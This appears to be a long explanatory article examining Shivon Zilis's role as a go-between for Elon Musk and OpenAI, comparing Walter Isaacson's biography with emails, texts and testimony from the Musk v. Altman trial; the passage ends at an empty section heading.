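# Shivon Zilis as Musk's link to OpenAI and Neuralink: Isaacson's "Elon Musk" and the later court record

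## What Isaacson's biography says about Zilis

Shivon Zilis is a Canadian technology executive and former venture capitalist. She began advising OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2016 and sat on the board of its original nonprofit from 2020 to 2023. From 2017 she also worked for Elon Musk at Tesla and the brain-implant company Neuralink. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in February 2018, and Zilis stayed involved with OpenAI for the next five years while working for him.

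That overlap became evidence in Musk v. Altman, the federal lawsuit that Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. A jury heard the case in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Much of the interest in Zilis there concerned her role in passing news and views between OpenAI's leaders and Musk. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* came out in September 2023, before the lawsuit and before the public had seen her messages. By then, Isaacson had spent two years around Musk and had also talked with Zilis.

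OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, names Musk as its primary funder at the start and values it at $852 billion at the time of the trial. Isaacson (2023) traces Musk's motive to Google in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an adaptation from the book that TIME ran six days before the book's publication. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind despite Musk's efforts to stop the sale, and Musk and Altman wanted a counterweight whose software anyone could use. They thought many competing AI systems would check one another and so be safer than a few controlled by corporations.

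Musk left the board after what Fortune (2023) calls a power struggle. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit to take investors' money, and Microsoft became a major investor. Musk's lawyers later argued that OpenAI had breached its charitable trust.

### Her posts

Zilis graduated from Yale in 2008 and worked at IBM before she moved into investing. She told the jury in 2026 that her interest in AI went back to the age of 13, when she read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil about machines that overtake human intelligence, as Local News Matters (2026) reported. Her main posts since then:

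- **2012 to 2018:** founding member of Bloomberg Beta, an early-stage venture capital firm with Bloomberg as its only backer. Forbes put her on its list of young venture capitalists in 2015 and noted that she looked for startups with new uses for data and machine learning.
- **From 2016:** adviser to OpenAI, part-time and unpaid, with no vote.
- **2017 to 2019:** project director at Tesla, on the team for chip design and for Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system.
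- **From 2017:** director of operations and special projects at Neuralink.
- **2020 to March 2023:** member of OpenAI's nonprofit board.

Business Insider took the Neuralink start date from her LinkedIn profile. The date is consistent with Fortune (2025), which reported that she had worked there for nearly eight years by March 2025. Fortune also named her among the people Musk relied on to keep up with Neuralink while he ran five other firms.

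Zilis's jobs overlapped heavily. In 2017 she was an investor at Bloomberg Beta, an adviser to OpenAI, a project director at Tesla and an operations director at Neuralink. Short profiles tend to present these jobs as consecutive. Fortune (2022), for instance, placed her work at OpenAI before her job at Neuralink, although she was on OpenAI's board at the time. This mistake hides the overlap, which was the feature of her career that later mattered most in court.

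### Two years beside Musk

Isaacson told Apple News that he set two conditions before taking on the book. He wanted two years at Musk's side, not just a few interviews, and Musk could neither control the text nor read it in advance. Musk agreed, somewhat to Isaacson's surprise. *Elon Musk's biographer* (Irish Times, 2023) says Isaacson "embedded himself" with Musk for two years. He followed Musk along Tesla's assembly lines, and he told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that Musk never went back on the arrangement.

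So edits by Musk cannot explain what Isaacson leaves out about Zilis. But Musk could still choose what to show or mention to Isaacson, and an independent biographer can still repeat his subject's faulty memories or misunderstand what he is told. For example, Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink, his satellite internet service, switched off near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack. Isaacson then accepted Musk's correction that Musk had instead refused a request to switch it on.

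Isaacson shadowed Musk for the two years before September 2023, so his access began around the autumn of 2021. He did not witness OpenAI's founding, Musk's exit or Zilis's first five years around the laboratory, and he relied on what people told him afterwards. He was there for roughly the last year and a half of her time on the nonprofit board, but shadowing Musk would not have shown him private messages like the 2018 text in which Zilis wrote of keeping "info flowing", which emerged through a lawsuit.

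The book's structure also makes Zilis easy to lose sight of, because it goes company by company and her work lay between the companies. In an interview with GeekWire, Isaacson agreed that he had cut the book into small stories because Musk's life was so chaotic. Most of the 95 chapter headings give a company or a theme and a span of years. OpenAI has one heading, for 2012 to 2015, and chapter 94 returns to AI chatbots in 2023, when Musk started a rival company. No heading covers OpenAI from 2016 to 2022, which is most of Zilis's time there. The headings are only a rough guide to the contents, though, since the OpenAI chapter runs ahead to 2018.

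### Companion and strategist

In the TIME adaptation, Isaacson introduces Zilis as a Neuralink executive who had been Musk's "intellectual companion on artificial intelligence" since the founding of OpenAI eight years earlier. Musk was by then preparing to compete with OpenAI, but Isaacson does not mention that Zilis had advised it, served on its board for about three of those eight years, or briefed Musk about it.

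Isaacson dates Zilis's companionship with Musk slightly too early. She met Musk through her work at OpenAI, which began in 2016 according to the start date given in court. OpenAI's founders had announced it in December 2015, so neither its founding nor a date eight years before the March 2023 scene can be right. The error is probably a matter of months, and Isaacson may have rounded. But dating the acquaintance from the founding suggests that Zilis knew Musk through the circle of founders, when she met him through her position at OpenAI.

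The book comes a little closer to that position. A reader's summary of chapter 68, *Father of the Year (2021)*, describes Zilis as a former AI investor who worked at OpenAI and then managed Neuralink, and calls her Musk's intellectual partner. These are the summariser's words, and like Fortune, they place the Neuralink job after the OpenAI one.

Isaacson quotes Zilis at more length in chapter 69. *Elon Musk by Walter Isaacson*, a set of reader's notes, quotes the passage, which is about the lessons that people around Musk drew from Polytopia, a strategy video game. A player may face six or more hostile tribes at once, and hitting back at all of them uses up the player's resources. Zilis thought Musk was doing this in life. She coached him to fight on fewer fronts, which she called "front minimization", and tried without success to teach him the same restraint on Twitter. Musk and Mark Juncosa,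 one of his senior engineers at SpaceX, in turn told her that she could never win until she took charge of the strategy, and she recognised her reactive style of play from how she behaved at work.

The passage shows that Zilis could tell Musk bluntly that he was making a mistake, and that he heard her out even when he ignored the advice. Someone in that position could plausibly have shaped how he saw OpenAI, but the advice is about his quarrels in general, and the passage doesn't mention OpenAI.

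### Neuralink and the 2018 break

Zilis's job at Neuralink fit her role as Musk's partner on AI, because he wanted the company to help protect people from dangerous AI. Musk feared AI systems that would develop goals of their own. In Isaacson's account, one remedy was to use chips that connect brains directly to computers, tying AI systems so closely to people that they would act as extensions of individual human wills. The Neuralink chapter of *Elon Musk* describes implants that would first help people with neurological diseases such as ALS to use computers. Sales would fund the research, and in a few decades the company would reach what Musk called its "ultimate goal of protecting us against evil AI".

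Musk's second argument covered the case where AI turns out to be friendly. At a Neuralink presentation in November 2022, he asked how people could make sure that they "get to go along with the ride", and described a general device that could interface with every part of the brain. A faster link between a brain and a machine does not determine which controls the other. But for the portrait of Zilis, whether the plan was sound matters less than Musk's belief in it. He saw OpenAI and Neuralink as two answers to the same danger. On that view, an executive at one who also advised the other was working on a single problem, and a biographer who adopted Musk's view would have had little reason to ask about conflicting loyalties.

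By 2018, according to Isaacson, Musk thought that OpenAI was falling behind Google and tried to persuade Altman to fold it into Tesla. OpenAI's team refused. Altman stepped in as president and started the for-profit arm, while Musk went ahead with a rival AI team to work on Tesla's Autopilot. Musk recruited Andrej Karpathy, a computer vision specialist, from OpenAI for that team. Altman told Isaacson that the move angered some of his staff but that he understood it, since Tesla was going to become an AI company and would compete with OpenAI for the same people.

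Isaacson quotes Altman on the rivalry over talent between OpenAI and the competitor Musk set up inside Tesla, but he leaves Zilis out of this story, though she worked with both companies. She worked on Autopilot at Tesla from 2017 to 2019 and advised OpenAI during the same years. When Musk set up the competitor, she was already a project director on Autopilot, the product it would serve.

The shorter version in TIME also gets the order of events wrong. There Isaacson says Musk responded to OpenAI's refusal by building rival AI teams, and he lists Neuralink first. Fortune's *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk’s mysterious brain chip startup* says Musk founded the company in 2016, and Zilis joined it the year after. In the book, Isaacson lists Neuralink among the projects that came out of Musk's general interest in AI, and only then turns to the quarrel. The error was presumably introduced when the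 text was shortened. A reader of the TIME version could conclude that Zilis joined Neuralink after Musk had fallen out with OpenAI, when she was at both before the break.

Isaacson's example of how Musk learned about OpenAI after leaving it is a direct confrontation. In February 2023 Musk summoned Altman to Twitter, told him to bring OpenAI's founding documents, and challenged him to justify turning a donation-funded nonprofit into a business that could make millions. Altman said that it was all legitimate and that he held no shares himself. He offered Musk shares, but Musk declined. Zilis, who was in her last weeks on OpenAI's board at about this time, has no part in the episode.

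Isaacson writes that Musk put $5 million into DeepMind, about a decade earlier, "as a way to monitor what it was doing". He draws no such connection between Zilis and OpenAI. His passages on her work and on Musk's 2018 break with OpenAI do not describe an information channel, which was revealed later in the litigation.

### Austin, March 2023

Musk texted Isaacson in March 2023 that he had important things he could discuss only in person. When Isaacson reached Austin, Texas, he found Musk with Zilis. Musk had them leave their phones behind because someone could use the phones to listen in. He agreed only later that Isaacson could print what he had said about AI.

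Musk spoke mostly about the danger of AI. He said that computer intelligence was growing exponentially while human intelligence levelled off, and that the moment when AI would race ahead on its own "could happen sooner than we expected". He wondered aloud whether Twitter deserved so much of his time. Then he told Isaacson that he needed to work on making AI safe, so he was starting an AI company. This was xAI, which he planned to run himself. In April he gave its first recruits three goals: a program that could write computer code, a politically neutral chatbot to compete with OpenAI's GPT models, and eventually a general AI that would pursue truth.

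Zilis's one contribution to the scene as Isaacson published it is the phrase "batch processing", her name for Musk's long silences, after the old computers that queued tasks and ran them when they had spare processing power. Isaacson does not record what she thought of the new company. The scene is good evidence that Musk trusted her with a plan he would not discuss near a phone, but it gives no evidence that she had told him anything about OpenAI, since all the new information in it comes from Musk.

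On March 23 Becky Peterson reported in The Information that Zilis had stepped down from OpenAI's board, citing Zilis's LinkedIn profile and a person familiar with the move. Peterson noted that the departure followed Musk's public criticism of OpenAI, most recently over its limits on what ChatGPT would say. Isaacson gives no day for the Austin talk, so it is unclear whether Zilis was still an OpenAI director when she listened to Musk describe his plans for a competitor. If she had already resigned, she heard them as a Neuralink executive, the only professional title Isaacson gives her in the adaptation he published that September.

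## What the emails and texts show she passed between Musk and OpenAI

The first emails appeared about six months after Isaacson's book. On March 5, 2024, days after Musk first sued, OpenAI published some of his emails to argue that he had backed plans for a for-profit company, as Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*. Court filings then made more public, including several of Zilis's written reports to Musk. In December OpenAI (2024) published a second batch, which included some of her text conversations. By October 2025 a federal judge had unsealed her exchange with Musk about his departure, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk* (2025), while OpenAI was still pressing both of them for more documents. The trial added exhibits. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk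 v. Altman* (2026) lists those released up to May 1, and archives such as Tech Emails let anyone search a selection.

Each side mostly made public what it thought would help its case. OpenAI blacked out parts of the messages it posted, and it accused Musk of quoting Brockman's private journal out of context. A message is therefore good evidence of its date, wording and recipients, but much weaker evidence of what the people it discusses knew about it.

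### Between the two sides in 2017

By mid-2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and began discussing a for-profit company with Musk. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) describes Zilis in this period as "Elon's liaison to OpenAI". The company's December 2024 post had called her a liaison "between Elon and OpenAI", which presents her as an intermediary rather than Musk's representative.

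The earliest messages fit the older wording better. On July 13 she texted Brockman to ask how a meeting with Musk had gone. Brockman told her that Musk doubted whether a nonprofit was still the right structure, and that he was going to ask someone for a donation. Zilis replied that she would "try to work it for ya". Brockman was telling Musk's employee what Musk had said, and she was offering to help OpenAI raise money.

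*Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026) quotes an August 20 note in which Zilis wrote that Musk's $5 million for the third quarter was on hold. OpenAI's founders did not yet know, and she warned of "a big psychological impact on them if they find out". Musk did not tell Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, until September 1, and they negotiated with him during the twelve days in between.

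Zilis spoke with both men in that interval, at Brockman's request, and reported to Musk on August 28. She summarized the conversation as seven open questions. Three concerned how much control Musk would have and for how long, and the others concerned his time, the split of equity and how much money to raise. The founders' one firm condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across most kinds of work. They could accept Musk giving more time and having more control, or less of both, but not less time and more control. They also wanted to raise far more than $100 million, because they thought their data center alone would cost that much.

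Zilis told Musk she was not advocating any of this, "just structuring and sharing the information I heard". But she also told him she disagreed with Brockman's instinct to split the equity equally, and she ended with a list of terms she thought would satisfy the two men. Musk answered seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company."

Brockman and Sutskever almost certainly wanted their questions to reach Musk, because only he could answer most of them. It's less clear whether they wanted him to have the list of terms. Zilis had put it together from their passing remarks, and Musk could see from it roughly what the other side would accept.

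She also relayed Musk's position to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's account of their texts, she told Brockman on September 4 that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent. Her message to Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, shows that she sympathized with Musk. She wrote that the founders would not go ahead without a guarantee that Musk's control would end, and that "you and I can argue that's stupid all we want".

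The talks collapsed on September 20. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, copying Zilis, that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

Two days later, Zilis wrote to Musk in the morning that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't leave to do something else. Altman had asked to speak with her that afternoon, and she said she would pass on anything she heard. Just before six she wrote that Altman was happy to keep the nonprofit but had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever. He found their messages "childish at times" and was taking ten days away to decide how far he could work with them. He also doubted their belief that donations could bring in hundreds of millions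 of dollars, because he saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

Musk learned within hours that the three people he was negotiating with had fallen out and disagreed about how much money they could raise without him. Altman had sought the conversation and knew that Zilis worked for Musk. The email doesn't show whether Altman meant his complaints about his colleagues to be passed on.

For early October the evidence is of a different kind, because it comes from OpenAI's 2026 post and not from a message. According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted three things as proof of their commitment to the nonprofit:

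- two more board seats for him
- a promise that they would not quit for some period
- a non-solicitation agreement, which would limit their freedom to recruit colleagues if they left

They considered the terms but never accepted them. When they asked whether a for-profit company with Musk was still possible, she relayed that it might be, but not for another six to nine months. OpenAI wrote this during a lawsuit against Musk, but the demands are consistent with the September emails, in which Musk asked for a commitment to stay and Zilis reported that the founders expected to give a guarantee.

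She also withheld information from OpenAI. Lopatto reports that Musk seems to have suggested that Zilis, Birchall and Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, join OpenAI's board, which would have given him control of the nonprofit. Zilis wrote to Teller that she had not told the OpenAI team about the idea.

Brockman also kept from Musk what he wrote in his notes of November 6, that "the true answer is that we want him out". The same notes record a talk with Zilis, who had asked how a nonprofit would ever raise billions. OpenAI maintains that its founders' preference for a for-profit was no secret, since they had shared their thinking with Musk "and his key staff". That may be true of the preference, but the notes do not record Brockman telling Zilis that he wanted Musk gone.

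That month Musk was considering an AI laboratory inside Tesla, and Zilis emailed him a list of ideas to save him time. One was to make OpenAI a subsidiary of Tesla, and another was to bring Altman over as the "anchor" of Tesla's AI work. She also emailed Altman possible structures for OpenAI, including a for-profit company with a public mission and a company alongside the nonprofit (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

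### "To keep info flowing"

Musk announced his departure to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever on a video call in February 2018. Around then, Zilis texted him to ask whether he wanted her to stay "close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing" or start pulling away. She wrote that the "trust game" was about to get tricky and that she wanted guidance on how to do right by him. Musk chose "close and friendly" and added that he was going to try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla.

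Zilis wrote to Musk that Sutskever had looked "visibly devastated" after Musk left the call, and that there was some probability Musk could get him if he wanted to. Musk didn't take this up. He answered that OpenAI had little chance of becoming a serious force if he focused on AI at Tesla.

This is the most damaging exchange for Zilis among the published messages, only partly because of the phrase about information. The word "keep" implies that information was already flowing, but OpenAI's leaders knew that, having used her to reach Musk for months. They had much less reason to expect her to ask him whether to stay friendly with them, or to help him judge which of them he could hire. Musk told her about a plan to recruit from the organisation she advised, and no published message shows her warning OpenAI about it. Its leaders did already know that he was willing to take their staff, because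 he had hired Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI the year before.

In her next long report, on March 25, Zilis told Musk that several large companies might invest in OpenAI for a return capped at 50 times their money, and that Karpathy had three candidates in the pipeline for Tesla's AI team. She also reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" of OpenAI and needed to send a one-line resignation, backdated to February 20.

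In the same email, she wrote that Altman was willing to have her join the board and step down if she developed a conflict of interest, but that she thought it best to remain "an ambiguous advisor" for now, unless Musk felt differently. If her account is accurate, Altman saw the potential for a conflict two years before she became a director.

### The email of April 23, 2018

Her follow-up a month later is the best single test of what information she passed on. In the thread, which The Verge lists as exhibit 233, Zilis wrote that her news came from a conversation with Altman. For each item, the question is whether someone outside OpenAI could have known it that day.

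| What Zilis told Musk | Could an outsider have known? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI would sell equity with a fixed maximum return, through an unusual subsidiary | No. OpenAI announced the structure in March 2019. |
| The first round would start within four to six weeks, with most of the money probably from LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman | No. |
| OpenAI's bots were doing better than expected at five-a-side Dota 2, a team video game | Only in part. Its win in the one-against-one version dated from August 2017, but the team version's progress was internal. |
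| The bots' rapid improvement had some staff worried that AGI would come sooner than they had thought | No. |
| OpenAI expected to beat *Montezuma's Revenge*, another video game, shortly | No. |
| Zilis had moved most of her OpenAI hours to Neuralink and Tesla, and could move some back to "OpenAI oversight" | No, but this was news about her own work. |
| Altman and Brockman had invited her onto an informal advisory board | No. |

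Nearly everything in the email was inside information, but that does not make it a leak, because Altman was the source and was due to speak with Musk that Tuesday. Zilis wrote that Altman wanted to explain the subsidiary to Musk himself, so she probably told Musk about the fundraising only about a day early. Altman may have been happy for Musk to hear that staff were worried, but he may also have been confiding in Zilis as an adviser. The email doesn't show which, or whether he knew she was writing it.

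Zilis's offer of more "oversight" reveals more about her relationship with Musk than the news she passed him. She advised OpenAI without a vote, and Musk was supposed to have left. Yet she told him that her hours there had fallen "naturally" when he stepped off the board, and asked whether she should increase them again. She also asked for his preference on the advisory board. On a charitable reading, "oversight" was a careless word for advice, left over from the months when Musk still co-chaired OpenAI, but she was still letting him decide how much time she gave to an organisation he no longer helped to run.

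Other messages from 2018 show that OpenAI's leaders were willing to brief Musk directly. On April 2 Altman sent him the unpublished draft of OpenAI's charter, copying Zilis, and asked for his thoughts. On August 31 Altman emailed him the terms for investors in the planned for-profit, which Zilis forwarded to Birchall. In November Musk told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he got "verbal and email updates every few weeks from Sam Altman". In December Altman sent Musk an email with at least as much inside news as the one Zilis had sent in April, covering OpenAI's robot hand, its progress on language and a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft.

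This makes it hard to treat everything she passed on in 2018 as secret. Altman plainly wanted Musk informed. But his willingness to share research and fundraising news does not mean he approved everything Zilis wrote, and it certainly does not extend to her thoughts on recruiting Sutskever.

### The board years

Zilis joined the nonprofit board in 2020. Directors learn of deals and disputes before others do, so a report from her to Musk while she was on the board would matter more than anything in the 2018 emails. No such report appears in OpenAI's posts, The Verge's list or the accounts of her testimony cited here. Her latest message in The Verge's list is from March 2019, when she pointed out a line in OpenAI's draft announcement about Musk having left the board.

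Lopatto, who watched Zilis testify, does not believe that she kept quiet to Musk about the Microsoft deals she approved as a director. Lopatto bases this on Zilis's loyalty to Musk and her earlier habit of withholding things from OpenAI, and cites no document. The suspicion is reasonable, since Zilis and Musk worked together and had no need to write anything down. But OpenAI's lawyers had sought her communications with Musk and had good reason to show the jury any damaging ones.

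Musk's own messages are a small point in Zilis's favour. When he complained to Altman in October 2022 about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, he linked to an article in The Information and gave no detail that he could only have got from a director. This doesn't prove much, because someone with a source on the board might still cite the press.

The published texts from these years mostly show Altman asking Zilis, who was then an OpenAI director and also worked for Musk, how to handle him. On October 23, 2022, Altman sent her a screenshot of that complaint, in which Musk called the valuation a "bait and switch", and asked what she suggested. He also checked with her that she had once offered Musk stock and that Musk had said no. Zilis confirmed that Musk had declined, said it was unclear what was really bothering him, and advised Altman not to text back immediately. That evening Altman sent her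 a draft to look over, then sent it to Musk before she had answered.

On February 9, 2023, Altman asked her whether it was a "good idea for me to tweet something nice about Elon". Zilis's own lawyers produced that text, according to Particle.news' *New Court Filing Shows Sam Altman Asked Shivon Zilis Whether to Praise*, and Altman praised Musk on X within a week. But on February 17 Musk called OpenAI a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft", and the next day Altman texted him about how much the public attacks hurt. Altman and Zilis stayed on good terms. When the board fired him that November, eight months after she had left it, she texted him that she hoped he was OK.

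On February 25, 2023, Zilis texted a friend, "Have to resign OpenAI board btw". She explained that Musk's "effort" had become well known and that there was "nothing to be done" once he started a competitor and recruited from OpenAI. Her wording suggests that she knew about the project before word of it spread, but the text doesn't show how long she had known or whether she had told anyone at OpenAI. Musk registered xAI on March 9. Zilis had already heard about his plans when he laid them out for her and Isaacson in Austin that month.

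## What witnesses said under oath, and how reporters described her role

The messages don't settle what OpenAI's leaders knew about Zilis's reports to Musk, or what she told him once she was a director. Lawyers could ask her at the trial, where Musk's side called her on May 6, 2026. Local News Matters described her as a key witness for both sides because she had taken part in the 2017 talks about OpenAI's structure and had later voted for the Microsoft deal at the center of Musk's case. Her testimony needs some discounting because she worked for Musk and, as Field and Lopatto noted, his lawyers were also representing her.

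### Her own account

Brockman wanted Zilis as OpenAI's chief operating officer in its early days. She told the jury that she declined because the post made little sense when OpenAI had no products yet. She believed in the mission, though, and offered ten hours a week of free advice instead. She estimated that she worked 80 to 100 hours a week for Musk, finding bottlenecks and fixing them.

Reporters disagree about which companies she named. Local News Matters lists SpaceX, Neuralink and Tesla. Gold (2026), reporting for CNN, places her in senior roles at Tesla, xAI and Neuralink. Lopatto quotes her as saying that from 2017 she worked for Musk's "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI". Only Lopatto gives her own words, so that list is the safest guide to what she said about 2017. In it, Zilis counts OpenAI among the things she looked after for Musk. That was natural for 2017, when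 he was funding OpenAI and co-chaired it, but it suggests that she did not see advising OpenAI and working for Musk as separate jobs with separate loyalties.

Zilis acknowledged that she often told Musk and his aide Sam Teller about her conversations with the other founders in August and September 2017, and sometimes told them what was happening at OpenAI after Musk had left. She explained that some topics "maybe wouldn't land well over text" and that the founders wanted to reach Musk when he was in a good mood and had time to think, according to Luciano-Adams (2026) in California Insider. Her jobs at Tesla and Neuralink let her choose the moment. She said the founders were "kind of bad at speaking to each other sometimes", and that she was trying to get as much agreement between them as she could.

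Zilis testified that she stopped discussing her OpenAI work with Musk when she became a director. She answered "Certainly not" when a lawyer asked whether her job included funneling information to him while she was on the board.

A lawyer also asked whether her loyalties were divided. She replied that she had "an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity", which Hinchliffe (2026), in Fortune, and Gold both quote. The reply doesn't settle much, because someone who sincerely wanted that outcome and thought Musk was most likely to bring it about could give the same answer and still tell him everything.

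### The cross-examination

Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, spent much of her cross-examination comparing Zilis's answers with what Zilis had said in her deposition. The court watched two video clips of the deposition early in the questioning.

The sharpest exchange was about the February 2018 text in which Zilis asked Musk whether to stay close to OpenAI. She told the jury that Musk and the other founders were going through a "weird half breakup" in which they still met and he still gave money, and that she was asking whether he really wanted to continue. At her deposition she had not remembered this. "Your long-lost memories have been recovered," Eddy said. The judge sustained an objection from Musk's lawyers. Zilis explained that she had since gone through the documents many times.

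That explanation is partly fair, because rereading old messages does bring back memories. The half breakup was also real. Luciano-Adams reports that Musk had stopped his quarterly payments in 2017 but paid the rent on OpenAI's offices through 2020. But the motive Zilis recalled fits the text poorly. She had asked Musk what she should do and how to do right by him, not whether he wanted to go on with OpenAI.

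Her account of leaving the board changed in the other direction. At her deposition she said that Altman had called to tell her he had heard Musk was starting a competitor, and that she had answered, "Well if that's true, this is the time to resign." By the trial, Lopatto writes, she had forgotten the call. Her "if" matters more than the forgetting because it implies that she hadn't known about Musk's project, whereas her text to a friend in February 2023 treats it as something she already knew about and other people had just found out. She may have been guarded with Altman because the plan was Musk's to announce. If so, she was keeping Musk's secret from the chief executive of the organization she helped to govern, which is a different failing from leaking OpenAI's secrets to Musk.

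Eddy also asked Zilis about the hiring emails. After Tesla recruited Andrej Karpathy, Musk asked for a list of OpenAI's best people to approach. Zilis answered mostly about the AI laboratory Musk had considered building inside Tesla, which she called "an idea on paper" that "just never got legs". She said Tesla's AI work stayed with practical products such as Autopilot. But Musk did not need a new laboratory to hire people away from OpenAI, and he had told Zilis in 2018 that he was going to try.

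Her emails from the 2017 talks also show her arguing for Musk's side, which makes her more of an advocate than the word "intermediary" suggests. She wrote that Tesla would solve OpenAI's funding problem at once and "at least has option to bury" the work, and that the founders "haven't internalized the advantages" of the secrecy Tesla offered. On the stand she defended the secrecy, saying all four founders had thought it wise to keep early progress toward AGI quiet so as not to start an arms race. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026) reports that she also confirmed a Tesla board seat for Altman was "on the table" around late 2017. OpenAI was at least partly aware of all this, since she had made the case for Tesla to Ilya Sutskever herself.

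Several of her answers hurt Musk. She conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to do without a for-profit subsidiary. Eddy showed her documents showing that Musk knew about the subsidiary, considered investing, and declined while calling himself "supportive in spirit". Lopatto thought Zilis performed better under cross-examination than any earlier witness but did not find her truthful, partly because the memories she recovered tended to help Musk. Her concessions are some evidence against that view, though the documents left her little room to answer otherwise.

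### Microsoft, and her doubts about Altman

As a director, Zilis voted for OpenAI's multibillion-dollar deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023. The 2023 deal brought in $10 billion and gave Microsoft more rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Musk described it as the moment the other founders "stole the charity", so Eddy made sure the jury knew that Musk's own witness had approved it.

Zilis said she changed her mind later. Gold reports that she cited Musk's criticism of the investment and the role of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in Altman's return after the board fired him in November 2023. She recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was below, above and around OpenAI, and called this "terrifying". She said the protection they had built for the mission seemed to have "lost its teeth". By November 2023 she had been off the board for eight months, so her change of view cannot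 explain anything she did as a director.

Zilis voted for the 2023 deal, which makes it unlikely that she was acting as Musk's proxy on the board. He was already complaining about OpenAI's valuation in October 2022, so a director who took instructions from him would have had strong reason to oppose the deal, or at least abstain. Her vote is only limited evidence about whether she told him what happened in board meetings, since she could have voted independently and still talked to him afterwards.

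Late in her testimony, Field and Lopatto report, a lawyer asked Zilis about a text in which she had told Musk that OpenAI's structure was not "maximum profit" and that Microsoft was not in control. She could see the message but said of the memory, "it's not in my neurons". The date matters because she was an OpenAI director until March 2023. In the text she responds almost point by point to Musk's public attack on OpenAI of February 17, 2023, so she probably sent it soon afterwards, while she was still a director, although she could have sent it after she left.

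If she sent the message as a director, her statement that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk was not strictly true. But the message is a poor example of a leak, because she was defending OpenAI to Musk while he was attacking it, and the general structure of its for-profit arm had been public since 2019.

Musk testified that in the fall of 2022 he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment and "reacted quite negatively." Zilis was on OpenAI's board that fall and could have told him, though he cited only the press in the complaint he sent Altman in October.

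Musk's lawyers also used Zilis's years on the board to try to make the jury doubt Altman's honesty. She testified about two episodes that had worried her. Atkins (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, also reports that she twice raised concerns about Altman's leadership.

Zilis's first complaint was that OpenAI's management released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board beforehand. She said the whole board had voiced "extreme concern". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on the board with her, supported this in a video deposition, saying she had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Toner had no tie to Musk, so the complaint doesn't depend on Zilis's loyalty to him.

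The second was a proposal to buy large amounts of power from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman both had a stake. Both men disclosed their interest and stayed out of the vote. Zilis still thought the plan was "super out of left field", a major bet on technology unproven at scale, and said the discussion lacked candor. Brockman testified that the Helion deal was only a "non-binding" roadmap for later agreements. Her evidence is weaker here, since she was describing unease about a plan whose conflicts of interest the board knew about.

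### What Musk said of her

Musk, who testified a week before Zilis, described her both as a senior adviser and as his "chief of staff". Zilis denied that she had been chief of staff, and she was probably right about the title, since Teller held it during the 2017 talks. The difference matters little to her role in passing information to Musk, because either job would have involved telling him what he needed to know.

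OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk about the February 2018 exchange. "Well, I wanted to know what's going on," Musk said, according to Business Insider's *4 things you missed from Elon Musk's testy second day* (2026). Musk and Zilis gave the jury different sworn explanations of the same few lines. Zilis said she was finding out whether he still cared about the project, while Musk took "info flowing" literally. Both explanations can be true, but Musk's is much closer to the words she wrote, and he had less to gain from his.

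The same article gets the exchange slightly wrong. It says Musk asked Zilis to stay close to OpenAI and keep information flowing, but Zilis proposed this as one of two options and Musk chose it. The mistake makes her look more like an employee following an order than she was.

Savitt also showed Musk notes that Zilis made in August 2017, after a meeting at a San Francisco mansion. According to the notes, Musk told her to help set up a for-profit corporation for OpenAI and "make the next step" with it. "That's not my recollection," he said. Lopatto ranks Zilis's notes, which OpenAI used against Musk, as the most important evidence in the trial, above Brockman's diary, because she seemed to be the only person writing down what the four founders discussed.

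### The board's decision in 2022

OpenAI's directors had known since 2020 that Zilis worked for Musk. In July 2022, she disclosed a personal relationship with him that she had not told the board about. A news outlet was about to report it. The board considered whether she could stay and decided she could.

Brockman testified that other directors wanted to remove Zilis, but he, Altman and Sutskever wanted her to stay. Brockman had been friends with her for about a decade. Wang reports that he learned of her tie to Musk from the press but trusted her anyway, and Luciano-Adams quotes his reason: "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control."

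Lopatto calls Brockman and the board "incredibly naive". That seems too harsh given what they knew in July 2022, when Musk had no rival AI company and Brockman and Altman had relied on Zilis to deal with him for five years. But it is a fair criticism of how they handled the risk. By Brockman's account, the safeguard was trust in Zilis, and the trial coverage mentions no rule about what she could tell Musk or which votes she should sit out. Altman, at least, also had a practical reason to keep someone who could talk to Musk. Three months later, he asked her how to answer one of Musk's complaints.

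### Covert source or go-between

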